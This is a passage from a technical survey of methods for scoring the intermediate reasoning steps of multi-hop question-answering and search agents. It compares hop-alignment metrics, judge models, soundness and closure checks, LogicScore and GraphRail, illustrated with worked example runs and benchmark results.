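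A model can also send several queries at once. *M^3-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for models that work with images and software tools, allows several calls in one step and labels the step "multi-threaded" if at least two of them don't depend on each other. Traces without searches are harder to divide into steps. The model in Run 3 received its passages instead of searching for them, so an evaluator would have to split its written reasoning into claims, and two evaluators might split it differently.

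### Hit per Step

*MC-Search* matches steps to hops by their evidence. Its main alignment score is the fraction of gold hops whose evidence appears in some step of the trace:

Hit per Step = gold hops whose evidence the trace retrieved ÷ all gold hops

A passage or image counts only if it is exactly the gold one, and duplicates count once. Run 1 retrieved only A from the gold chain, so it scores 1/3. Run 2 scores 1 because it retrieved A, B and C, and the extra passage E does not lower its score. Run 3 also scores 1 if the evaluator counts the passages behind its written steps.

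These scores are identical to the runs' gold-evidence recall. The two measures always agree when every hop has its own gold passage, so Hit per Step, like recall, does not check the order of the steps. They can differ when two hops share evidence. One of the benchmark's example questions compares two pavilions at the Epcot theme park, and two of its four hops use the same photograph. A model that retrieves only this photograph has found one of three gold items but has the evidence for two of the four hops.

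Because extra steps cost nothing, the benchmark also reports Rollout Deviation, the difference in length between the two chains.

### Matching steps by similarity

Exact matching gives no credit for a passage that states the same fact in other words. *MC-Search* therefore also uses maximum-weight bipartite matching. It weights each pair of a gold hop and a predicted step by the similarity of their evidence, then chooses the set of pairs with the highest total weight, using each hop and each step at most once.

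Suppose that an embedding model gives these similarities for run 1:

| | Step 1 (A) | Step 2 (D) | Step 3 (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hop 1 (A) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Hop 2 (B) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Hop 3 (C) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The highest total is 1.0 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.9, from pairing hop 1 with step 1, hop 2 with step 3, and hop 3 with step 2. Always taking the best remaining pair gives only 1.0 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.7, because after pairing hop 1 with step 1 it pairs hop 2 with step 2, leaving hop 3 with step 3.

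Dividing this by three hops gives an average of 0.63, although run 1 never found the founder or her birthplace. The second copy of A gets credit for the founder hop because both passages mention Velden Works. The passage about the factory gets credit for the birthplace hop because both mention Norway.

Requiring a minimum similarity solves this problem. If a pair counts only when its similarity is at least 0.85, one pair remains and run 1 scores 1/3 again. On text-only chains, Gemini 2.5 Pro's Hit per Step was 21.6% with exact matching, 35.6% with a threshold of 0.95, and 41.3% with a threshold of 0.85. Most of the increase came at 0.95, so exact matching probably rejects many passages that are nearly the same as the gold ones. But high similarity doesn't guarantee that a passage contains the needed fact, since two sentences about the same event may differ only in the date.

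### How MC-Search built its reference chains

A language model generated the gold chains in *MC-Search*. The benchmark's developers grouped text and images from the same or closely related Wikipedia pages, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 21,000 questions from these groups. For each hop, it recorded a sub-question, the evidence's type (text or image) and identifier, and an intermediate answer. Filtering for unnecessary hops left 3,333 questions. The developers also removed rival evidence for individual hops from the collection to make each chain unique. The chains average 3.7 hops according to the paper's summary and 3.79 according to its detailed statistics.

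The questions have five shapes:

| Shape | Questions | Average hops | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-initiated chain | 1,306 | 3.82 | An image first, then text |
| Text-only chain | 945 | 3.65 | Text throughout |
| Parallel image-text fork | 680 | 4.01 | Image and text searches that do not depend on each other |
| Multi-images fork | 233 | 3.97 | Several images to compare, then text |
| Text-initiated chain | 169 | 3.17 | Text first, an image later |

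All six models tested without extra training had their lowest Hit per Step on parallel image-text forks, between 10.1% and 16.7%. The paper suggests that models often missed one of the two branches. Each search returned only one item, so a model had little chance of finding the second branch by accident.

The shapes don't always describe how the hops depend on each other. One text-only example asks about the Bentley Mulsanne's production dates and name, then its engine, then a special edition. The question names the car, so a model can look up these facts in any order. Gemini was instructed to make each sub-question build on the previous answer, but here it wrote three separate lookups. This doesn't harm Hit per Step, which ignores order, but a scorer that enforced the listed order would penalize models for departing from an arbitrary sequence.

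### Scoring the plan and the sub-answers separately

A low Hit per Step could mean that the model asked the wrong sub-question, or that it asked the right one but the search failed. *Beyond the Answer* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the sub-questions and sub-answers instead of the passages. Its measure, Plan-aligned Stepwise Evaluation, gives separate scores for planning and solving.

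The compared plans use placeholders for earlier answers. The gold plan for the Orla question would be "Who makes the Orla?", "Who founded X?" and "In which country was Y born?". A model that names the wrong firm in the first hop can therefore still get full planning credit for the second.

The matching starts with the gold sub-questions that depend on no others. It pairs each with the most similar sub-question in the model's plan, provided that this one is also independent and that the similarity is at least 0.7. It then moves to the next sub-question in both plans and repeats the test, stopping at the first failure. At this threshold, "What county is Jackson Township located in?" still matches "Which administrative territorial entity does Jackson Township belong to?", with a similarity of 0.81. The scores are:

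- Planning = total similarity of the paired sub-questions ÷ number of gold sub-questions
- Solving = total word-overlap F1 of the paired sub-answers ÷ number of gold sub-questions
- Global score = harmonic mean of planning and solving

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with the question of how many campuses there are in the institution that the Desert Studies Center belongs to. The model's two sub-questions had similarities of 0.94 and 0.82 with the gold ones, which gives a planning score of 0.88. It correctly identified California State University but answered 23 campuses, while the reference says 12, so its solving score is 0.5. The global score is 0.64, and answer accuracy is 0. (California State University did have 23 campuses for many years, so the mistake may be in the reference.)

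HotpotQA has no sub-questions to align with, so Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write gold steps for 8,394 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, using the original gold passages. Checks by people or programs found that at least 92% of the resulting plans and 88% of the step answers were right. People also scored traces from the researchers' own question-answering system, for comparison with the automatic scores:

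| Dataset | Planning, human | Planning, automatic | Solving, human | Solving, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 90.3 | 87.3 | 68.8 | 55.8 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 97.7 | 95.3 | 54.3 | 53.3 |
| MuSiQue | 89.7 | 78.3 | 33.8 | 31.1 |

The automatic planning score had its largest error on MuSiQue, whose longer questions give the matching more chances to fail. The solving score had its largest error on HotpotQA, partly because word overlap penalizes "McComb" when the reference is "McComb, Mississippi". Word overlap also gives partial credit to "William, Margrave of Baden" when the right person is Berthold. These opposite errors can cancel in an average, so the close agreement on 2WikiMultiHopQA doesn't show that the scores are right for individual traces.

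Scoring each hop separately shows how errors spread. On two-hop bridge questions, the system answered the first sub-question about as well as a comparison system that received the gold sub-questions. It had to build the second sub-question from its own first answer, and its F1 there was 12% to 26% lower than the comparison system's.

On HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, the system answered 26.4% and 29.8% of comparison questions correctly with a good plan but a solving score of 0.5 or less. The figure for two-hop bridge questions was about 2%. A model can get two people's birth dates wrong and still correctly choose which person is older.

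The method needs an explicit plan. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may not suit systems that decide on each search as they go, as many current search agents do.

### Giving the model shorter versions of the question

An evaluator can also find the hop where a model fails without aligning its trace with a reference chain. *AgenticRAGTracer* (You, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds longer questions by adding hops to shorter ones and keeps the shorter versions. For example, one question asks what type of church had been established in Amherst, Victoria, by 1857 (Wesleyan). The two-hop version asks which theological perspective that type of church is associated with (Arminianism). If a model can answer the first question but not the second, it probably fails at the second hop.

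The benchmark has 1,305 questions of two to four hops. Some are sequential throughout, while others start with a comparison. Language models wrote the questions, and three people reviewed each one. The reviewers agreed substantially on which to keep (Fleiss' kappa of 0.65).

For each three- or four-hop question, You and colleagues recorded the longest version the model answered correctly. The table shows the averages for four-hop questions, along with the number of steps models took on the sequential ones.

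| Model | Longest version, starting with a comparison | Longest version, sequential | Steps when right, sequential | Steps when wrong, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.20 | 2.40 | 4.48 | 8.25 |
| o4-mini | 3.23 | 2.11 | 4.72 | 7.78 |
| GPT-4o | 2.81 | 1.02 | 3.83 | 4.92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.94 | 0.93 | 4.17 | 2.76 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3.03 | 0.94 | 4.50 | 7.03 |

Ten of the 13 models averaged about one hop on the sequential questions, so they typically failed as soon as they had to use one answer to find another. Newer models may get further. Answer accuracy also doesn't measure how far a model gets through the chain. GPT-5's exact match was similar on the two kinds of four-hop question, at 22.6% for sequential ones and 26.6% for those that start with a comparison. Yet it typically got through three hops of the comparison questions and little more than two of the sequential ones.

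When models answered correctly, they took about as many steps as the question had hops. When they failed, some took too many steps and others stopped early. The step counts don't establish that the extra steps caused the failures, since a model that has already gone wrong will naturally keep searching.

You and colleagues attribute most failures to how the model first divided up the question. One question, for example, was about the player who kicked a 27-yard field goal for the 2009 UCLA Bruins and the team he faced in his sixth career game-winner. The model included the game-winner in its search for the player, although that detail belonged to the next hop. It then planned to look up the first professional team he had faced, which was not part of the question.

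They also attribute GPT-4o's poor results to its tendency to request fewer than two passages per search. This can't be the whole explanation, because Grok-3 requested nearly five and got no further on sequential four-hop questions.

The main weakness of this method is that it runs each version of the question separately. A model may answer the three-hop version correctly and then reason differently on the four-hop version. The method also scores only answers, so a correct answer reached by a shortcut counts as a success.

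### Partial credit for intermediate answers

Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *FinHopper*, look for the intermediate answers in a single response. Their benchmark has 200 financial questions of one to six hops, with 572 gold step answers that 16 financial experts verified through public search engines. A response with the correct final answer scores 1. Otherwise:

Score = 0.5 × gold intermediate answers stated or implied by the response ÷ all gold intermediate answers

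Under this rule, runs 1 and 3 both score 1, because their answers are correct and the evaluator never examines their steps. Run 2 scores at most 0.5, even though it found the founder's birthplace and run 1 didn't. The score can rank failed runs, but it cannot detect when a run reached the correct answer by luck.

On six-hop questions, most of DeepSeek-V3.2's score was partial credit. It scored 1.0 point out of 100 for correct final answers and 8.3 for intermediate answers, so it recovered about a sixth of those. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model overall, fell from 81.3 on one-hop questions to 31.1 on six-hop questions, and human experts fell from 94.0 to 64.4. The six-hop figures are uncertain because there were only 21 such questions, but the gap between the models and the experts is large.

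Wu and colleagues also labelled the first major error in a sample of failed traces. Planning errors were the most common (38%), as You and colleagues also found, followed by misuse of tools (31%), invented facts (17%) and misread search results (14%). The experts' checks make the gold answers more trustworthy, but they don't test how reliably the evaluator recognizes those answers in a response.

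### Judge models that compare whole chains

A judge model can read the predicted and reference chains and decide how well they agree. In *MC-Search*, Gemini 2.5 Pro gives each prediction four scores from 0 to 5, including one for alignment. The instructions for this score require the prediction to use only the given information, match the gold chain where relevant, and add nothing unsupported. A low score doesn't show which of these requirements the prediction failed.

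Computer scientists with PhD-level expertise scored 100 predictions in the same way. Their alignment scores had a correlation of 0.93 with the judge's, and a rank correlation of 0.79. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was scoring its own predictions, but GPT-5 and Qwen-VL-Plus gave similar scores to other samples of its predictions. This is decent evidence that the judge can generally tell good chains from bad ones. It is weaker evidence of how the judge treats unusual cases, which may be rare among 100 examples.

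*PiCA* (2026), a method for training search agents, instead has a judge pass or fail each search by comparing it with the gold sub-questions and sub-answers. A search can pass even if it returns nothing useful, as long as the model responds by searching again. It fails if it targets the wrong entity, or if the model doesn't use the answer in the results or takes the wrong fact from them. In run 1, the model never searches for the founder, and the search that found the factory would fail.

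### Where the scorers treat a trace differently

Several kinds of trace expose the differences between comparing passages, sub-questions and answers.

| Case | Hit per Step | Plan-aligned Stepwise Evaluation | Shorter versions of the question | Partial credit for intermediate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel hops in either order | Full credit | Full credit if the plan marks them as independent | Full credit | Full credit |
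| Two hops in one search | Depends on whether a step can match two hops | Often loses credit | Full credit | Full credit if the response states both answers |
| Valid chain with a different passage | Loses a hop | Full credit | Full credit | Full credit |
| Valid chain with different sub-questions | Depends on the passages retrieved | Can lose all credit | Full credit | Can lose credit if the final answer is wrong |
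| Right sub-answer from a wrong passage | Loses a hop | Full credit | Full credit | Full credit |

**Parallel hops.** If a question asks which of two founders was born first, a model can look up either one first. Most of the scorers ignore order, and *M^3-Bench* explicitly compares the calls within a step as an unordered set. Plan-aligned Stepwise Evaluation will wrongly match only one of the lookups if the model's plan makes one depend on the other. *PiCA* instructs the judge to compare each query with the gold sub-question for that step, so a judge that followed this literally could fail both searches if the model searched in the opposite order. But a scorer that ignores order can't detect when a model does sequential hops in the wrong order.

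**Merged hops.** Suppose a model searches for "founder of the company that makes the Orla" and receives A and B together, then finds C with a second search. The model has all the gold evidence, but one-to-one matching can pair the first search with only one hop, so it scores 2/3. This will happen often in real systems, where a search usually returns several passages. In *Only Ask What You Don't Know* (2026), the ten passages from a preliminary search included 61% of the gold documents on average. The paper therefore gives a model credit for gold documents found in either the preliminary search or the later plan. A language model does the matching, and four researchers audited the results.

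**Other valid chains.** A model that uses the newspaper profile F instead of B loses a hop under exact matching, though a similarity threshold may restore it. Plan-aligned Stepwise Evaluation doesn't use passages, so it gives full credit. It works less well when the model divides the question differently from the gold plan. Liu and colleagues give the example of a question about which company marketed the smartphone that Phoebe Ruguru used to make a 2014 film. The gold plan identifies the phone and then the company. The model first identified the film's title, then the phone and then the company, and answered every sub-question correctly.

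The scorer paired the model's question about the title with the gold question about the phone, at a similarity of 0.78. The next pair reached only 0.45, so the matching stopped. By the formulas above, the planning score is 0.78 ÷ 2 = 0.39. The solving score is 0 because the title of the film, "Saidia", shares no words with "iPhone 4s". The global score is therefore 0, even though the chain is correct. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the scorer matched only part of the plan for 9.2% of HotpotQA traces, 3.7% of 2WikiMultiHopQA traces and 26.7% of MuSiQue traces. It matched none of the plan for another 6.4%, 0.5% and 3.9%, respectively. Some of those plans were presumably bad, so these figures don't measure how often the scorer rejects good ones.

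Benchmark designers can reduce the problem by removing questions with several valid routes. In *VisSearch-Bench*, Wu, Nie and colleagues (2026) wrote 204 visual search tasks and discarded those with a shorter path than intended. A judge model could recognize a valid alternative, but there is little evidence on this. *MC-Search* used GPT-5 to rewrite the reference answers, including the intermediate ones, for 250 questions, and the two models tested kept the same ranking. This shows that the judge tolerates different wording, but it doesn't test different routes, because the sub-questions stayed the same.

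Suppose a model retrieves A, E and C and correctly fills in the founder's name from memory. Hit per Step is 2/3, which shows that the model never found the evidence for the founder. The scorers that compare only answers don't detect this gap in the evidence. If the model instead retrieves B but misreads the founder's name, Hit per Step gives full credit for that hop, but those scorers find the error in the sub-answer. MuSiQue and *MC-Search* record both the evidence and the intermediate answer for each hop, so an evaluator using either could require a step to match both.

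## Whether the steps follow from the evidence and reach the answer

Hop alignment can penalize a model for taking a valid route that the annotators did not write down. An evaluator can avoid this by comparing the trace with the question, the evidence and the submitted answer instead of a gold chain. The most common such check, used in RAGAS, is whether the evidence supports each statement. But in runs 1 and 2 the evidence supports every step, yet the steps do not justify the answer.

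### Soundness, alignment and closure

Chu and colleagues separate three properties of a trace, each of which either holds or fails:

- **Local soundness (L):** the evidence and the preceding steps support every substantive step. A step is substantive if deleting it would remove a fact, an inference or a calculation, so headings and restatements of the question don't count.
- **Alignment (A):** the trace pursues what the question asks for, with the same entity, relation, constraints and type of answer.
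- **Closure (C):** the claims in the trace, taken as true, establish the submitted answer.

A trace is globally sufficient if it has both alignment and closure. If ℓ is 1 for a sound step and 0 for an unsound one, then:

L = ℓ₁ × ℓ₂ × … × ℓₙ

G = A × C

One unsound step therefore makes the whole trace unsound. Chu and colleagues call a trace reliable if L and G are both 1. If L is 1 and G is 0, they say the trace falls into the local-global gap.

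Closure doesn't depend on whether the steps are true. Suppose a model misreads passage C, writes that Ida Marsh was born in Sweden, and answers "Sweden". The trace is unsound, but it is globally sufficient because its target is right and its answer follows from its steps. Closure also doesn't depend on whether the target is right, which alignment covers.

The table shows these definitions applied to the Orla runs. Run 1 is judged by the passages it retrieved, and run 2 is assumed to have written out all three hops before answering.

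| Trace | Local soundness | Alignment | Closure | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Run 2 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Run 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misreads C and answers "Sweden" | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Chu and colleagues call run 1's failure "path deviation". Run 2 shows "answer decoupling", in which the steps establish the reference answer but the model submits a different one. They also describe "incomplete reasoning", in which an aligned trace establishes neither the submitted answer nor the reference answer. For example, a model might find Velden Works and Ida Marsh, never state where Marsh was born, and answer "Norway". Run 3 passes every check because none of them removes evidence.

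*CORA* (2026) defines a similar property for models that reason about images. It labels a response inconsistent if the answer contradicts the reasoning, or if the reasoning provides no substantive evidence for the answer. This label covers both answer decoupling and incomplete reasoning, which need different repairs. A model with incomplete reasoning may need another fact, whereas run 2 already had all the necessary facts.

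Soundness and alignment errors can be hard to tell apart. In the earlier trace, the step that calls Marsh the chief designer of Velden Works is unsound. But an annotator could also call the trace misaligned, because its steps lead to the designer's birthplace instead of the founder's.

### How often sound steps miss the answer

Chu and colleagues measured how often these failures occur on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. They gave the models the passages instead of having them search, so missing evidence could not explain a failure.

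To remove faulty questions, two people first checked 1,300 questions to see whether the passages supported exactly one answer and whether the reference answer matched it. A third person settled disagreements. Only 866 questions passed. They rejected 7% of the 2WikiMultiHopQA sample, 17% of the HotpotQA sample and 58% of the MuSiQue sample. The most common reasons were that the passages did not connect the relevant facts (165 questions) and that the question was ambiguous or badly formed (155).

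*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) checked the questions automatically, using a language model to extract fact triples from the gold passages and then searching for a connected path to the gold answer. It found no such path for 7.2% of validation questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA, 3.1% in HotpotQA and 14.2% in MuSiQue. This agrees with the previous check on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but is at most a quarter as many faults on the other datasets. Part of the difference arises because a path search can't reject a question for being ambiguous. It may also accept connections that a careful reader would not. An evaluator who doesn't screen out faulty questions will blame models for the faults, especially on MuSiQue.

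Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Ministral-3-8B each answered the 866 questions in numbered steps, which produced 2,598 responses. These are fairly small models, and the Qwen models ran with their thinking mode off, so current frontier models may fail at different rates.

Two of six annotators independently labelled each response. They judged the steps and the alignment before seeing the submitted answer, and judged closure before seeing the reference answer. This order kept annotators from judging weak reasoning more favourably because the answer was correct. Another person reviewed 823 responses, nearly all because the annotators had disagreed.

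Annotators agreed much more about answers than about traces. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.99 for answer correctness, 0.80 for closure, 0.74 for alignment and 0.73 for the soundness of steps. Small disagreements about steps also add up over a trace, so annotators agreed on 95.1% of steps but on only 89.9% of traces when deciding whether every step was sound.

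The final labels divide the responses as follows:

| Local soundness | Alignment | Closure | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1,914 | 73.7% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 371 | 14.3% |
| No | No | Yes | 132 | 5.1% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 94 | 3.6% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 47 | 1.8% |
| No | Yes | No | 29 | 1.1% |
| No | No | No | 7 | 0.3% |
| Yes | No | No | 4 | 0.2% |

In 145 responses, every step was sound but the trace was globally insufficient. That is 7.0% of the locally sound responses and 46.3% of the 313 globally insufficient ones. Answer decoupling accounted for 69 of them, path deviation for 51 and incomplete reasoning for 25. The answer was wrong in 132 of the 145, and these made up 27% of all wrong answers. The other 13 had correct answers, as run 1 does.

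Unsound steps were still the more common problem, occurring in 539 responses. In 371 of these, the trace was nevertheless directed at the right target and established its answer. Of the 936 unsound steps, 42% contained factual claims that the passages did not support. Another 27% were wrong about what the passages established, such as claims that the evidence was insufficient when it was not.

### Automatic checks of each property

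Chu and colleagues tried three automatic measures of evidence support on the 2,598 responses. RAGAS and VeriScore both measure the fraction of claims that the evidence supports, and both ran on the recent model GPT-5.6 Luna. AlignScore uses a smaller trained model to score each step against the passages, then averages the scores.

They compared these with two detectors that are not given the evidence. An alignment judge, also GPT-5.6 Luna, reads the question and the steps and judges whether the trace pursues the right target. A closure detector, a model trained to recognize logical entailment, estimates whether the steps establish the submitted answer. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged at most 5% of the 1,914 reliable traces. The table shows the percentage of each kind of failure that the detectors found.

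| Detector | All gap cases | Path deviation | Incomplete reasoning | Answer decoupling | Locally unsound traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGAS | 11.0 | 9.8 | 20.0 | 8.7 | 40.8 |
| VeriScore | 9.7 | 11.8 | 4.0 | 10.1 | 39.5 |
| AlignScore | 6.2 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 10.1 | 10.9 |
| Alignment judge | 42.1 | 66.7 | 60.0 | 17.4 | 51.8 |
| Closure detector | 42.8 | 13.7 | 64.0 | 56.5 | 13.7 |

A detector that flagged traces at random would find about 5% of the failures, so AlignScore was close to useless on the gap cases. This is partly by definition, because the evidence supports every step in these traces and AlignScore doesn't take the submitted answer as input. RAGAS and VeriScore do, so they could in principle have caught answer decoupling, but averaging probably hides the error. If run 2 makes three supported statements and gives one unsupported answer, it scores 0.75 and would pass a low threshold.

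RAGAS and VeriScore also missed about 60% of the traces with unsound steps, the failures they are designed to find. The alignment judge found more of these traces than either did, even though it had no access to the passages. About a quarter of the locally unsound traces were also misaligned, which explains some of the judge's success.

The alignment and closure detectors find different failures, so an evaluator needs both. Each missed more than half of the gap cases when used alone. Chu and colleagues used a stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, to evaluate their training method, E-Closure. They gave it the annotators' guidelines and had it assess each property separately. It found 126 of the 145 gap cases and wrongly flagged 11 others. Unlike the smaller detectors, it also received the reference answer to grade correctness. Even so, the result suggests that automatic evaluation can find most of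 these failures if the judge checks alignment and closure as well as support.

GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with people least often on local soundness, although it matched them on 97.3% of traces. Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, built a harder test of how well models judge local soundness. They collected traces from ten models and chose those on which three judge models disagreed. People then labelled each of the 2,044 steps in 437 traces and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.82). About half the material came from multi-hop questions and the rest from logic exams.

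Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best judge, with an average F1 of 81.5 for separating supported from unsupported steps. GPT-5.4 scored 78.5, the open model Gemma-4-31B 77.5, and Llama-3.1-8B 45.8. The test consists of disputed traces, so these scores understate how well the judges would do on ordinary ones. However, they show that a small judge model is a poor choice for difficult steps.

The instructions also affect a judge's score. Gemma-4-31B scored 68.8 when it was asked only whether each step was supported, and 77.5 when it was also given a list of error types. For multi-hop questions, the list covers claims that no passage supports, claims that contradict a passage, facts attached to the wrong entity, and overlooked evidence. Judges were worse at naming the type of error than at detecting one, and GPT-5.4's F1 for naming the type was 58.4.

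Pham and colleagues count a claim as supported only if it rests entirely on the supplied text, whereas Chu and colleagues also let an inference rest on preceding steps. Suppose a model wrongly writes that Marsh was born in Sweden, then concludes that the founder of Velden Works was born in Sweden. Both statements are errors under Pham and colleagues' rule, but an evaluator using Chu and colleagues' rule could count only the first. The trace is unsound under both rules, but the percentage of unsound steps can differ.

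### LogicScore's linked paths

Another approach is to test whether the steps form a continuous path. Yan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LogicScore*, apply this to answers that contain an explanation with citations, followed by a short answer. A language model first breaks the explanation into simple propositions. They arrange these as a Horn clause, a logical rule in which several premises together lead to one conclusion:

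short answer ← P₁ and P₂ and … and Pₙ

The Completeness score works backwards from the gold answer:

1. Find the propositions that mention the gold answer.
2. Take the other entity in one of these propositions as the bridge.
3. Look for another proposition that mentions the bridge, and take its other entity as the new bridge.
4. Continue until a proposition mentions the entity in the question.

Completeness is 1 if the search finds such a path and 0 otherwise. It therefore needs a gold answer but no gold chain. A related score for redundant steps uses the same path.

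Determinateness tests whether the explanation leads to the short answer. A language model answers the question again, given the explanation but not the original documents. The score is 1 if the new answer means the same as the original one. Determinateness resembles closure, but it doesn't require the original answer to be correct.

In one of Yan and colleagues' examples, the question is who owns the record label of the guitarist on the *Top Gun* theme. The explanation identifies the guitarist as Steve Stevens and names an album he released. It then moves to Warner Bros. Records, a subsidiary of Warner Music Group, without connecting Stevens or the album to that label, so Completeness is 0 even though the short answer, Warner Music Group, is correct. Determinateness is also 0, because the model that answered again from the explanation chose James Conkling, whom the explanation names as the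 label's founder.

Yan and colleagues tested more than 20 models, giving each one the gold passages mixed in with distractors. The table shows Completeness and then Determinateness for six of them.

| Model | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 72.6 / 99.2 | 81.0 / 92.5 | 60.1 / 87.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.7 / 98.6 | 85.8 / 94.7 | 59.2 / 94.1 |
| Claude 4.5 | 78.3 / 98.1 | 85.9 / 92.0 | 63.9 / 89.7 |
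| Qwen3-235B | 73.8 / 98.9 | 86.0 / 96.7 | 60.9 / 95.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.4 / 97.7 | 81.3 / 91.0 | 52.1 / 86.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 54.9 / 84.3 | 60.2 / 69.7 | 28.6 / 66.0 |

The stronger models usually gave the answer that their explanation implied, but their explanations often lacked a path to the gold answer. This problem was worse on questions with more hops. On MuSiQue, GPT-5.1's Completeness fell from 65.4 for two-hop questions to 42.5 for four-hop questions, and Claude 4.5's fell from 69.5 to 53.7.

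Completeness partly measures answer accuracy. A model that reaches the wrong answer may never mention the gold answer, and its Completeness is then 0 even if its steps are connected. These figures therefore don't mean that about 40% of the strong models' MuSiQue explanations had logical gaps.

Yan and colleagues also leave some doubt about which models did the judging. They describe using each model to assess its own Completeness and Determinateness, but elsewhere they name GPT-4o mini and o4-mini as the original judges. If each model judged itself, a small model's low score could reflect poor judging as well as poor reasoning.

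Human annotators checked 100 randomly chosen cases and found that 96.8% of the conversions into propositions were correct. Their overlap with the program (the number of cases both marked as having the property, divided by the number either marked) was 94.4% for Completeness and 92.0% for Determinateness. But the annotators were told to judge Completeness by looking for an unbroken path between the question entity and the gold answer, which is also what the program looks for. The agreement is therefore good evidence that the program finds such paths, but much weaker evidence that a path means the reasoning is valid.

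In Run 1, the gold answer is Norway, which appears in "Velden Works has a factory in Norway". This makes Velden Works the bridge, and "Velden Works makes the Orla" contains the entity in the question. This completes a path from Norway to the Orla, so Completeness is 1. The procedure doesn't require the relations along the path to match those in the question, so a factory's location connects the firm to Norway as well as a founder's birthplace would. Determinateness may not help either, since Norway is the only country in the explanation.

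Yan and colleagues give a real example of a deviating path that Completeness does catch. The question was where Ulrich Walter's employer has its headquarters. Gemini 3 Pro's explanation went from his postdoctoral position to Argonne National Laboratory and then to Chicago. It never mentions the gold answer, Cologne, so it contains no path to that answer. The same mistake would have scored 1 on Completeness if the laboratory had been in Cologne.

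Comparison questions cause a different problem. In the question about *Moonstruck* and *Please Give*, the gold answer is one of the films named in the question. Under the procedure above, a single statement about *Moonstruck* could count as a complete path, even if it gives neither director's date of birth.

Determinateness is more useful for run 2. A model that reads the run's explanation should answer "Norway", but the submitted answer is "Sweden", so determinateness is 0. Completeness is 1 because the steps lead to the gold answer.

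### GraphRail's comparison of triples

A scorer has to check relations as well as entities to catch run 1. *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails* (Jeon, Yoo and Lee, 2026) does this with GraphRail, a system for checking search agents. GraphRail uses small language models to turn the question, the retrieved documents and the reasoning into triples. It then compares the triples using fixed rules, without a gold answer or a judge model.

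The triples for the question leave unknown entities blank. For the Orla question, they might be:

- (X, makes, Orla)
- (Y, founded, X)
- (Y, country of birth, Z)

GraphRail tries to match each requirement to a triple among the document triples and the reasoning triples. An embedding model selects the three most similar candidates, then compares the known parts of the requirement with each candidate one by one. A candidate's score is its lowest similarity on any part, and it needs at least 0.60 to match. After matching the first requirement, GraphRail replaces X with Velden Works in the second.

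Taking the lowest similarity prevents a shared entity from hiding a wrong relation. Suppose GraphRail compares (Y, founded, Velden Works) with (Velden Works, has a factory in, Norway). The shared entity has a similarity of 1.0 because the system allows subject and object to switch places. If the similarity between "founded" and "has a factory in" is 0.4, the candidate scores 0.4 and fails, whereas the average of 0.7 would have been accepted.

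Each requirement then receives one of six labels:

| Label | Match in the documents | Match in the reasoning | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Yes | Yes | They give different values for the same unknown |
| Unsupported | No | Yes | The reasoning states a definite value |
| Grounded | Yes | Yes | Their values do not conflict |
| Unused | Yes | No | None |
| Open | No | Yes | The reasoning states no definite value |
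| Missing | No | No | None |

GraphRail also checks other definite claims in the reasoning, including those that don't correspond to any requirement. When it audits a finished trace, it compares each claim only with documents the agent retrieved before making that claim. It marks the trace as faulty if any claim is unsupported or in conflict, or if a requirement is still missing at the end. Unused evidence alone does not count as a fault.

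In run 1, the firm is grounded but the founder and country of birth are missing, so GraphRail would mark the trace as faulty, assuming the embedding model gives the wrong relations a low enough similarity. Run 3 would pass because all three requirements are grounded.

Run 2 would probably pass too. Its documents and reasoning both give Norway as Marsh's birthplace, and GraphRail doesn't separately compare the reasoning with the submitted answer. It would detect the contradiction only if it extracted "Sweden" as a further claim about Marsh's birthplace. Kwon and colleagues' checker, which corrects a model's steps as the model writes them, looks first for loops and disconnected steps, then for entities or relations that the passages don't support, and then for wrong relations between entities that do appear in the passages. Its last category, "Final Answer", covers traces like Run 2, whose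 steps are valid but don't reach the correct answer.

### GraphRail against judge models

Jeon and colleagues tested GraphRail on traces from three search agents, using 500 traces for each agent and dataset. People labelled which traces contained errors. Recall is the share of faulty traces that a checker flags, and precision is the share of flagged traces that are faulty.

The table shows the results for HotpotQA traces from Search-R1, a model trained to alternate between reasoning and searching. The last column follows from the precision and recall, given that Jeon and colleagues found errors in 54.8% of these traces. The last row shows the score of a checker that flags every trace.

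| Checker | Precision | Recall | F1 | Sound traces wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRail (4B) | 58.1 | 96.0 | 72.4 | about 84% |
| Self-RAG (7B) | 66.5 | 60.9 | 63.6 | about 37% |
| IBM Granite (8B) | 73.9 | 63.1 | 68.1 | about 27% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.8 | 56.2 | 67.0 | about 14% |
| Flag everything | 54.8 | 100 | 70.8 | 100% |

GraphRail found almost all of the faulty traces, but mainly because it flagged about 90% of all traces. Its F1 was less than two points higher than flagging every trace would give. GPT-4.1 mini missed many more errors but was much better at telling faulty traces from sound ones.

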